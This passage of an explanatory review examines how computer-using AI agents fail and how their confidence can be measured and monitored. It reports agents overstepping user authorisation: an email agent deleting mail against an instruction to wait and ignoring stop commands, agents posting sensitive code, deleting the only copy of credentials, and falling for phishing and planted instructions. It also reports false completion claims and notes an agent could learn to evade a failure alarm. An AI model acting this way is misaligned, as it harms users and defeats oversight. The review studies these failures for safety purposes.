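| Assuming what the user left out | Run the script that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts and the agent's guess deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | Protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

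The widely quoted average of 80.8% measures agents' intentions, but they carried out the bad outcome in 41.3% of runs. Part of the gap arises because nearly half the tasks in the third pattern are impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk. A language model judged the runs and agreed with human judges 93.75% of the time.

Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues wrote the tasks and refined them in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. The comparisons between models are more informative. Llama 3.2, a small model, had bad intentions in 88.8% of runs but carried them out in only 17.7%, because it wasn't capable enough. If models become more capable and their intentions don't improve, they will do more harm in such tests. Training for computer use may help, since Claude Opus 4 (63.3%), Claude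 Sonnet 4 (65.5%) and OpenAI's computer-use model (73.3%) had the lowest rates of bad intentions.

Instructions helped somewhat. Telling agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the average to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before acting lowered it to 61.4%. In some runs, an agent's actions did not match its reasoning, so a person who read only the reasoning could have missed what it did.

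The other models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models. However, *OSWorld 2.0* checked for side effects and found related behaviour in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. One agent uploaded a software project without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which left no free space.

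The three patterns call for different kinds of supervision. A person who sees the comment before the agent posts it will stop the death threat. The agent would avoid the second error by asking which script to run. But a user who believes that opening up the permissions protects the files will approve that action when asked, so the confirmation request helps only if it explains what the action does.

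### Falling for traps

*RiOSWorld*, by Yang, Shao and colleagues, includes tasks in which other people try to deceive the agent, which BLIND-ACT does not. Of its 492 risky tasks, 254 put the danger in the agent's surroundings, such as phishing sites, fraudulent emails and pop-ups. In the other 238, the danger comes from the user's request. Some of those requests are malicious, and others are careless, such as one to upload code to a public site without removing the passwords first.

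Yang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On phishing websites, the agents showed an intention to take the risky action in 99.2% of cases on average and completed it in 83.7%. The figures were 95.8% and 41.0% for phishing emails, and 90.3% and 57.2% for pop-ups and advertisements. The models differed widely. For example, GPT-4.1 completed the risky action on 14.0% of the pop-up tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 83.7%.

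These rates are also inflated by design, because Yang and colleagues ran tasks repeatedly and mostly kept those that often triggered the risk. They also made some traps easier to fall into, since the agents of the time might otherwise have failed before reaching them. All ten models are now old. The results show that an agent that behaves safely in chat can still fall for a trap on a web page, but they aren't a good estimate of how often current agents do. They also don't show whether a person watching would have noticed in time.

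### Doing more than the user authorised

An agent can finish the task, cause no damage, and still do something the user never authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often this happens. They drew 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authorisation from social media, news reports, legal documents and research papers, and turned them into 286 test tasks. For each task, they defined in advance which actions would be unauthorised. The agents worked through software tools, files and commands, not through the screen.

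In one test case, the user asked the agent to find out why a program wouldn't compile and to consult a forum. The agent posted a reply on the forum from the user's account, including sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix. A user who checked only the answer would have been satisfied, and the run would have passed a benchmark that graded only the result.

Agents went out of scope in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The study tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each in three software frameworks and at two levels of reasoning effort. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. These models are much more recent than those in BLIND-ACT and RiOSWorld, although the study didn't include GPT-6 Astra.

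Some obvious remedies made little difference:

- Agents that completed the task overstepped about as often as agents in general (19.1%).
- More reasoning effort changed the rate only from 19.3% to 19.1%.
- In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so caused direct harm and in 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Protecting agents from attackers would also leave most of the problem in place. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in what led the agent to act outside the task's scope. Malicious instructions planted in its surroundings did so in 17.6% of runs, and ordinary pressures did so in 23.5%. Examples of ordinary pressures in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) include a vague request, conflicting permissions, and something close to the task but not part of it.

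Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often where the limit was easy to notice. The simulated user also always answered and refused every out-of-scope proposal, whereas a tired person might approve some. Some agents that asked still overstepped, possibly because they had asked about something else.

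19.2% is probably too high an estimate for everyday use. The tasks imitate situations in which agents had already overstepped, and the forbidden actions were deliberately left available in the test environment. A product can remove some of them, for example by giving the agent an account that can read the forum but not post. However, the tasks were short, and other oversteps went unrecorded because the count includes only actions defined in advance.

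Computer-using agents also take shortcuts when they meet an obstacle. *OSWorld 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In about a third of the tasks, the agent bypassed the interface that a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from an application. One agent repeatedly forced the office program LibreOffice to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Such shortcuts aren't always harmful, and editing a file directly can be the quickest way to make a change. But a person watching the screen can't follow them. Wang and colleagues found that some errors by CoAct-1, an agent that mixes code with clicks, were invisible in the screen recording that users reviewed. The agent succeeded on 60.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks but only 41.8% of users' own tasks.

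### When an instruction to wait fails

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had this problem on 23 February 2026. She had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox for weeks without trouble before giving it access to her real one. According to SmarterArticles, a blog that quotes her posts on X, she told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It started deleting emails anyway. From her phone, she told it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

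The agent had permission only to read and suggest, but it deleted emails. Her instruction to confirm with her first existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and no software outside the model blocked deletions until she approved them. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, and the sentence appears to have been lost when the system condensed the emails to fit the model's working memory. A fixed rule of the kind that Magentic-UI uses would still have applied, provided its developers had classed deletion as irreversible. The stop command also didn't work from where she was.

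Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it answered that it did and that it had violated the instruction. That answer isn't good evidence about the cause, because her question had just reminded the model of the rule. The agent had behaved well many times on her test inbox, but she had never seen it handle that much email, so her experience there wasn't good evidence about how it would behave on the real one.

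The same article includes a coding example from research by Yubin Qu and colleagues. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is given a clean-up job and deletes every file it finds, including the only copy of a file of login credentials. The user had authorised some deletion, so they might well have said yes if the agent had merely asked "delete these files?" To refuse, they would have needed to know that no other copy existed.

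Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such stories. Zhang and colleagues warn that their 44 cases come from public sources in English and may reflect which failures people choose to share. People are likely to talk about a deleted inbox, but even the user may not notice an unauthorised reply on a forum. Still, a single case can show how a particular safeguard fails.

### Undoing the damage

If an agent could reliably repair its own mistakes, an overlooked error would do less harm. But in *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each agent's activity, even though most runs ended with errors. That figure measures effort, not success, but it gives some support to Zhou and colleagues' assumption that an agent doesn't recover until the user steps in.

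Agents can also do damage by persisting with an impossible task. When agents in BLIND-ACT failed to create the 20,000-gigabyte partition through the normal settings, they switched to more powerful terminal commands. Shayegani and colleagues report that this sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. The agents should have stopped when the normal settings failed and told the user that the request was impossible.

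Researchers have begun to test recovery separately. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) starts a "recovery agent" on a screen where something has gone wrong and gives it a screenshot of the state it should return to. The agent has to compare the two to find its way back. In one version, it also gets a written description of that state and of the steps that first led there. For a real user, software would need to have saved such a record before the error.

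A screen that looks the same as it did before an agent's mistake doesn't prove that the damage is gone. If an agent publishes a secret access key, it can delete the post and restore the page, but the user still has to replace the key because somebody may have copied it.

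## How well agents can tell when they are likely to be wrong

An agent can't take back a leaked key or an email that a colleague has read, so it helps to know in advance which actions are likely to be wrong. The agent's own claim that it has succeeded doesn't help much. In *CURA*, 19.3% of the desktop agent's claims of success were false.

An agent that states a number could do better, but only if the number tends to be lower when the agent is wrong.

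### Scoring a confidence signal

Suppose an agent makes n purchases and states its confidence in each. To measure calibration, a tester sorts the purchases into bins with similar stated confidence. For bin m, let n_m be the number of purchases, acc_m the share that were right, and conf_m the average stated confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of the bins:

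ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Discrimination has a separate measure, the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. For every possible confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right purchases above the threshold against the share of wrong ones above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right purchase has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

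AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Each of the three invented agents below, including A and B from the earlier example, gets 70 out of 100 purchases right. The last column shows how many of the 30 wrong purchases a user would find by checking the 30 purchases with the lowest confidence.

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Errors found |
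|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every purchase | 0 | 0.50 | about 9 |
| B | 99% for the 70 right ones, 95% for the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 1.00 | 30 |
| C | 90% for 50 purchases (45 right), 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | about 15 |

Agents A and C are equally well calibrated, but only C's numbers help the user choose what to check.

A developer can fix agent B by rescaling its numbers, since past results would show that it is right when it reports 99% and wrong when it reports 95%. Until then, agent B, like the overconfident ticket agent, may skip checks that are worth making. Rescaling can't help agent A, which gives every purchase the same number, so poor discrimination is the more serious defect.

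Treated as a signal with two values, the completion claims in *CURA* have an AUROC of about 0.51.

The calibration error also depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Agent B scores 0.29 if its two confidence levels have separate bins and 0.28 if they share one. The difference hardly matters here, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of bins can change which method looks best.

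### Where a signal can come from

Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents. The older methods assume a single question with one answer that can be marked right or wrong. An agent's uncertainty can also come from a web page or a tool, and the older methods don't handle this well.

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence as a number. This takes little extra computation and needs only text output, so it works with models whose internals are inaccessible. But models tend to give high, round numbers, and training on human preferences can make them more overconfident. The number can also shift with what the user seems to want to hear. To rate its confidence in an action, the model has to predict how the website will respond as well as judge its own choice. It may correctly infer that the user wants Saturday but be unable to detect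 that the page shows availability from the day before. Lin and colleagues also cite evidence that an agent's confidence that it needs a tool can be too high while its confidence in the final answer is too low, or the reverse, so a single correction can't fix both.

Another method samples several attempts and measures how far they agree. For text, researchers group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. Actions are harder to group than sentences. Whether two clicks on a website are equivalent depends on the user's goal. Two differently worded database queries may return the same result, and the same query may return something else an hour later. Attempts can therefore disagree because the website changed, even when the model is not uncertain. If all ten attempts read the same outdated page, they will agree on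 the same mistake. An agent also can't repeat an irreversible action, such as buying nonrefundable tickets, to compare the results, so it has to compare proposed actions before taking any of them or practise on a copy of the site.

Token probabilities can be used to estimate an agent's chance of success without repeated attempts at the task. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each a probability. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a simple method that averages the probabilities of all the tokens in a run and fits a curve to convert the average into a chance of success. It leaves out the final submission step because that step contains nothing of the solution. The method requires access to the probabilities, which a closed model may not provide. The probabilities also measure how predictable the wording was, which isn't the same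 as whether the action was right. On the desktop tasks in *CURA*, token probabilities predicted failure no better than the length of the run did.

A developer with fuller access to the model can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Probes need so little compute that they can run at every step. On factual questions, they sometimes pick up signs of an error that the model's answer doesn't show. Lin and colleagues found no study in their collection that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions also works for actions in long runs with tools.

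**Holistic Trajectory Calibration**, introduced in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), trains a separate predictor on the agent's runs. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects runs, keeps the probability of every token, and labels each run a success or a failure.
2. Software reduces each run to 48 numbers. They describe how confidence changed between steps, what it was at the first and last steps, how stable it was, and how the run was structured.
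3. A logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, learns the weights from the labels. A penalty on large weights keeps it from fitting quirks of a small sample.
4. For a new run, the model returns one probability. The aim is that of all runs rated 80%, 80% succeed.

Because the predictor learns from outcomes, it can detect patterns that lead to failure even when the agent's own confidence score stays high. But labelled runs are slow and expensive to collect, and a single user can't supply enough. The predictor may also need new data when the agent or its tasks change. A rating that depends on the last step can help a user decide which finished runs to check, but it comes too late to stop a ticket purchase. To do that, the predictor must work from the steps taken so far.

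These methods all examine the model, and none can establish that a web page is accurate. For screen-based agents, Lin and colleagues distinguish doubt about whether the agent has found the right element on the screen from doubt about whether its action is right, given that element. Suppose the agent misreads the 11th as the 17th in the museum's calendar. Its later reasoning may still be sound, and its confidence reasonable given the date it read. A label that records only whether the whole task succeeded can't show which kind of error occurred.

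An agent that is unsure about a page should check again, for example by reloading the page or comparing it with a second source. Coding agents can check their work more easily because they can run a program against tests, but there is no comparable test for which date a user wanted.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated run

Suppose an agent chooses a date and then a ticket type, gets each right 90% of the time, and always reports 90% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step. Multiplying the two numbers gives an 81% chance that both choices are right, but the real figure depends on how often the agent gets both wrong together.

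| How the errors fall in 100 runs | Runs with both steps right | Product of the two confidences |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10 runs get both steps wrong | 90 | 81% |
| The errors are independent | 81 | 81% |
| 10 runs get the date wrong, 10 others the ticket type | 80 | 81% |

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact relation, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes:

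P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps are each right 90% of the time, the chance that both are right is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their being right and can't fall below −1/9. The uncertainty grows quickly with more steps. For 20 steps that are each right 98% of the time, multiplying the rates gives 67%, but the true chance that all 20 are right can be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

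Multiplying the probabilities that each step is right gives the chance of a run with no errors, if each probability assumes that every earlier step was right. Estimating these probabilities takes many labelled runs, and few runs reach the last steps without an earlier error. The chance of an error-free run also differs from the chance of success, because an agent that notices a mistake and repairs it can still succeed.

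The simple product is too high if the agent is overconfident at each step, and too low if errors cluster in certain runs. Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence had the larger effect when models answered chains of questions, so the product overestimated success. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, errors clustered, and multiplying the steps' actual success rates gave too low a figure for both models tested, at every length beyond a few steps. The API agents that Wan and colleagues tested also completed far more long chains than multiplication predicted. A developer who knows only the confidence in each step therefore can't tell whether the product is too high or too low.

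### How overconfident agents are

A better approach is to estimate how likely the whole run is to succeed at several checkpoints, not only at the final answer, and to compare those estimates with what happened. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this, the Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE). Their definition of calibration requires the estimates to be right at each checkpoint separately, among the runs that reach it.

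The checkpoints are separated because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 200 runs reach step 5, the agent gives each a 70% chance of success, and 150 (75%) succeed. Only 100 of those runs are still going at step 40. The agent again gives each a 70% chance, but only 60 succeed. Pooling the two checkpoints gives 300 predictions of 70% and 210 successes, which is exactly 70%. The pooled result hides that the agent is too optimistic about long runs, where a user most needs a warning.

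Lin and colleagues found this pattern in real runs of up to 50 steps, testing four models in three experiments. Pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Four models and three experiments are too few to establish how agents behave in general, and the experiments described above used questions and a text game, not a desktop. But the baseline result is a warning that an agent can appear to know when it is in trouble even though its stated confidence only reflects how long it has been working.

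Run length predicts failure well on desktop tasks too. In *CURA*, failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. By itself, the number of tokens the agent had written predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.802. A combination of eight signals reached 0.828, but the difference could be due to chance.

Other 2026 results show overconfidence directly. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems that audited 750 clinical cases by searching patient records with software tools, not through a screen, and had to state their confidence as a percentage. Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, although the three tested got only 70–72% of cases right in the half of the data used to set up the study. Across the 16 systems, the AUROC of stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.56 to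 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was nearly uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.12), so more accurate systems were no better at picking out their own mistakes.

A weaker screen-based agent in *CURA*, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 32.1% of the 361 desktop tasks. Only 44.9% of its claims of completion were true.

An agent's reasoning often contains doubts that its final report leaves out. *CURA* searched agents' reasoning for a preset list of phrases, such as "not working" and "going in circles". They appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, with an average of 25.6 occurrences per failed run and 3.5 per successful one. Failed runs are longer, which explains part of the gap. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported that the task was done. Software monitoring the reasoning could have noticed this, but someone reading only the final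 message could not.

### Asking, abstaining and handing over

An uncertain agent can ask the user, decline the task, or hand the work to someone else. The best response depends on the cause of the doubt, which a single confidence score doesn't show. If the user wrote "two tickets" without mentioning that one is for a child, only the user can clarify that. If the agent doesn't know whether the museum opens on Saturday, it should look that up, because asking would take the user's time and might get a wrong answer.

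One rule is for the agent to ask the question whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, and only if the gain is worth interrupting the user. That question may not be about the detail the agent is least sure of. For example, an agent may have no idea whether the user prefers a printed or digital ticket, but the answer is unimportant if the museum accepts both.

Abstaining makes most sense when the task is impossible as given. The desktop agent in *CURA* began each task with a feasibility check, during which it could read files and search the web but not change anything. After this check, the agent refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. By contrast, agents in BLIND-ACT sometimes damaged the machine while trying to create an impossible disk partition.

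Handing a decision to a person makes sense only if that person is likely to do better than the agent. Lin and colleagues describe a rule under which the agent defers when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. An agent can be very unsure and still have no reason to defer, for example if the user knows even less than it does about a train company's refund policy.

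*READY or Not* shows how much discrimination matters when people take over the doubtful cases. Its systems decided questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If a system's stated confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a clinician. Let s be the share of cases accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

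R = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system, aiming for an R five points above the 76% target to allow for luck. They then tested the fixed threshold on the other half. A system passed only if a cautious estimate of R, the lower end of a 95% confidence bound, reached 76%.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
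| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.681 | 0.601 |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest h at which the system still passes | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human work to pass (96 more reviews per 1,000 audits) because its confidence is a less reliable sign of when it is wrong.

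These results depend on an assumption by Chatrath and colleagues that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, whichever cases a system sent to a clinician. No clinician reviewed the cases. If the true figure were 75%, Sonnet 5 would still pass, but GPT-5.4 would not. Reviewed cases might end up right less often than average cases would, since a system with a good signal sends the clinician the hard ones.

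The review also leaves many errors uncaught. The table implies that Sonnet 5 was right in about 84% of the cases it handled alone, so in roughly 11 of every 100 audits it would make an error that no clinician sees. Sending more cases to review would catch some of these errors, but at a target of 85%, each of the 16 systems needed review in more than 90% of cases.

Models whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones didn't always need less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate at 66.4%, and Qwen's confidence had the higher AUROC (0.711 against 0.676), but Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in 33.9%. Qwen used too few distinct confidence values to set the threshold precisely, and the nearest available threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and met the target only by sending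 every case to a clinician. If an agent reports only "90%" or "100%" confidence, its user has very little choice about how much to check.

### An alarm during the run

In *READY or Not*, the agent finishes before anyone decides whether to review its work. This is fine for an audit, which changes nothing until somebody uses it, but too late for a purchase. *CURA* describes an alarm that can go off while a screen-based agent is still working. It doesn't ask the agent for its confidence or read the model's internal states. It only uses what the surrounding software can observe, in five steps:

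1. After each action, the software takes six measurements. They cover how often the recent reasoning contains phrases such as "different approach", how unusual the step is for that type of action, how much the new screenshot differs from a prediction, how much text the agent wrote, how its visits are spread over different screens, and how new the current screen is. What counts as usual comes from successful runs.
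2. It puts the six measurements on a common scale and adds them into one score for the step, S_t, in such a way that a higher score means more risk.
3. It updates a running total: W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5).
4. It raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold θ.
5. The developer sets θ beforehand on successful runs that played no part in building the measurements. The procedure picks a threshold that keeps false alarms under a chosen limit, with 95% confidence.

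Subtracting 0.5 at every step, without letting the total fall below zero, makes the effect of one odd step fade while lasting trouble builds up. With false alarms limited to 10%, the alarm threshold θ was 16.97. An agent that scored 2 at every step would raise the total by 1.5 each time and set off the alarm at the twelfth step, while an agent that never scored above 0.5 would not set it off at all.

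The agent used the model Qwen3.7-Plus. Of its 361 runs, 290 succeeded and 71 failed.

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs detected | Median steps between alarm and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

Detection was slightly lower, at 24%, 41% and 56%, on runs not used to set the threshold. An alarm that counted only the tokens written detected 27%, 34% and 38% at similar false-alarm rates. So the extra measurements are useful during a run if the user can tolerate some false alarms, even though they add little information beyond run length once the run is over.

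At the 10% limit, the alarm went off in about 30 failed runs and 19 successful ones, so roughly three in five alarms were justified. That share would be lower for a better agent. If an agent failed only 2% of the time and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in nine would be justified. A user who gets eight false alarms for each real one may well stop taking them seriously.

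Some of the risk could be predicted before the agent had changed anything. Measurements from the feasibility check, such as how long it took, gave an AUROC of 0.69, and adding measurements from the planning stage raised it to 0.74. A product could use these measurements to choose which plans a person should read closely.

The alarm works best when an agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% limit, it detected 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on media-player and document tasks. The failures it missed were typically short, smooth runs that ended with a confident claim of success. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1, whereas the same agent scored 0.99 when given the right content.

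The guarantee covers only false alarms, and only for the agent and tasks used to set the threshold. When a stronger model did the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled. All the results come from one benchmark and 71 failures of one agent. That agent wasn't trying to hide anything, but an agent trained to avoid the alarm could learn to keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases.

### Predicting failure and knowing whether to step in

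An alarm helps only if someone can then do something useful. *CURA* tested this with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, in place of a person. The original agent retried 70 of its 71 failed tasks. If the alarm went off, Opus 5 looked at the task, plan, recent steps and screen, and either gave a short correction or made the agent plan again, at most twice. This test used the 20% limit.

The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 runs, and 23 of the 70 tasks now succeeded. Having Opus 5 plan all 70 tasks from the start also made 23 succeed, so the alarm matched that result while using the stronger model about half as often. However, some tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt without help. According to *CURA*, ordinary variation between attempts could explain 13 changed results in each group.

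The interventions may also have caused some failures. The alarm had gone off falsely in 46 of the 290 successful runs, and when the agent repeated those 46 tasks under the same supervision, 8 failed. Chance could explain some of these failures too, but they have to be subtracted from the rescues. The net gain was 15 tasks, which raised the share of completed tasks from 80.3% to 84.5%. When every alarm simply stopped the agent, under a similar threshold, it completed 72.3% of tasks, fewer than with no alarm, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

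Lin and colleagues therefore separate the risk of failure from the benefit of stepping in. They define the intervention advantage of an action i, such as pausing to ask the user, as

A_i = E[U | take action i, history so far] − E[U | continue, history so far]

where U is how well the task turns out for the user and E is the expected value. Stepping in is worthwhile if A_i exceeds its cost. The cost-of-checking inequality for the train tickets is a simple case of this, in which a check before the purchase can prevent the loss.

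To decide whether to interrupt the user, an agent needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, whether it can still cancel the action, and whether the user could spot the error. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it has chosen the wrong date for $400 of nonrefundable tickets. If it asks just before paying, a user who catches 90% of such errors would prevent an average loss of $108. If it asks just after paying, the user can't prevent any loss, even though a perfectly calibrated estimate of the chance of error would still be 30%.

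Predicting whether help will work seems harder than predicting failure. *CURA* tested whether its measurements could distinguish failures that a better plan would fix from other failures, and they did little better than chance.

Failed runs often contain a warning that does not get the error fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 31%, an agent or tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. Claude labelled the runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The sample also contains only failures, and a warning that led to a successful repair would usually have kept a run out of it. The figures therefore show that raising a warning is not enough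 to ensure a repair, but not that warnings are generally useless.

The kind of response to an error matters too. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

For irreversible actions, the response also has to come before the action. *CURA* measures how early its alarm is by counting the steps left in the run, and reports a median of 31. This doesn't show whether the alarm came before an irreversible action such as a payment, which can happen at any point in the run. If the agent paid 40 steps before the end, an alarm 31 steps before the end is too late.

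## Whether people make good use of stated uncertainty

In *CURA*, a second model responded to every alarm, whereas a person may overlook an alarm, disbelieve it, or not know what to do about it. A statement of uncertainty can prevent a mistake only if it is accurate and arrives before the agent acts, and if the user understands it and has a better option than accepting the agent's choice.

Experiments have tested these conditions mostly on answers to questions. No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing people how sure a computer-using agent is during a task helps them catch more of its mistakes. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for agents' confidence during tasks, confidence indicators on computer-using agents, and uncertainty highlighting in coding tools found none, though they would have missed work published elsewhere. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*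 (2026) lists this as an open problem and calls for user studies on which ways of showing an agent's uncertainty help people decide when to rely on it.

### What readers take a model's confidence to be

A language model's answer can sound much more certain than the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigns to that answer) warrants. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence.

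The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and readers generally thought the models more accurate than they were. So the models' explanations left out useful information about which answers were doubtful. The size of the gap depends partly on the questions, which Steyvers and colleagues chose to cover all levels of model confidence. The models got only 50–63% of them right. This even mix of questions probably makes internal confidence look more informative than it would be on ordinary questions.

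In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by anything from no explanation to a full one. Readers were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty, but also when the explanation was longer. Their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra text didn't help. A computer-using agent's trace can be very long, so it may raise users' confidence in the same way, although the experiment didn't test traces.

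*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, also found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a reader something specific to check.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound too sure, though they tested neither. One is that people prefer detailed explanations and developers train models on those preferences. The other is that a model that has already given an answer may then write whatever makes that answer look right.

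To estimate what would happen if the phrases matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings from the second experiment in which the two happened to match. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore use an accurate statement of doubt, at least to judge whether an answer is likely to be right.

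### When the signal is inaccurate

People rarely notice when an AI's stated confidence is too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people guess which city a photo showed, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people in the 80% group recognised that the AI was overconfident, and 29% of those in the 60% group recognised that it was underconfident.

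The wrong numbers still changed what people did. People adopted wrong suggestions at a rate of 41% with the overconfident AI, compared with 28% with the calibrated one. With the underconfident AI, they rejected right suggestions more often. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, and the other two raised it by about 7. A ten-point gap between stated confidence and actual success is also small compared with the gaps found in some real agents. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success when they succeeded 22% of the time. Users may notice an error that large more easily, however.

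In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, and people adopted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI. But they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more good ones, so their results did not improve significantly. They needed to adjust the AI's stated confidence by ten points rather than trust every suggestion less. Software can make that adjustment before the user sees the number.

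Inaccurate hedges can appear to help if the AI is wrong often enough. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to the start of half the AI's answers, chosen at random.

| Group | All questions right | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
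|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedges raised accuracy even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have made people more careful in general. Participants who saw these hedges got 75.7% of the hedged questions right and 73.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

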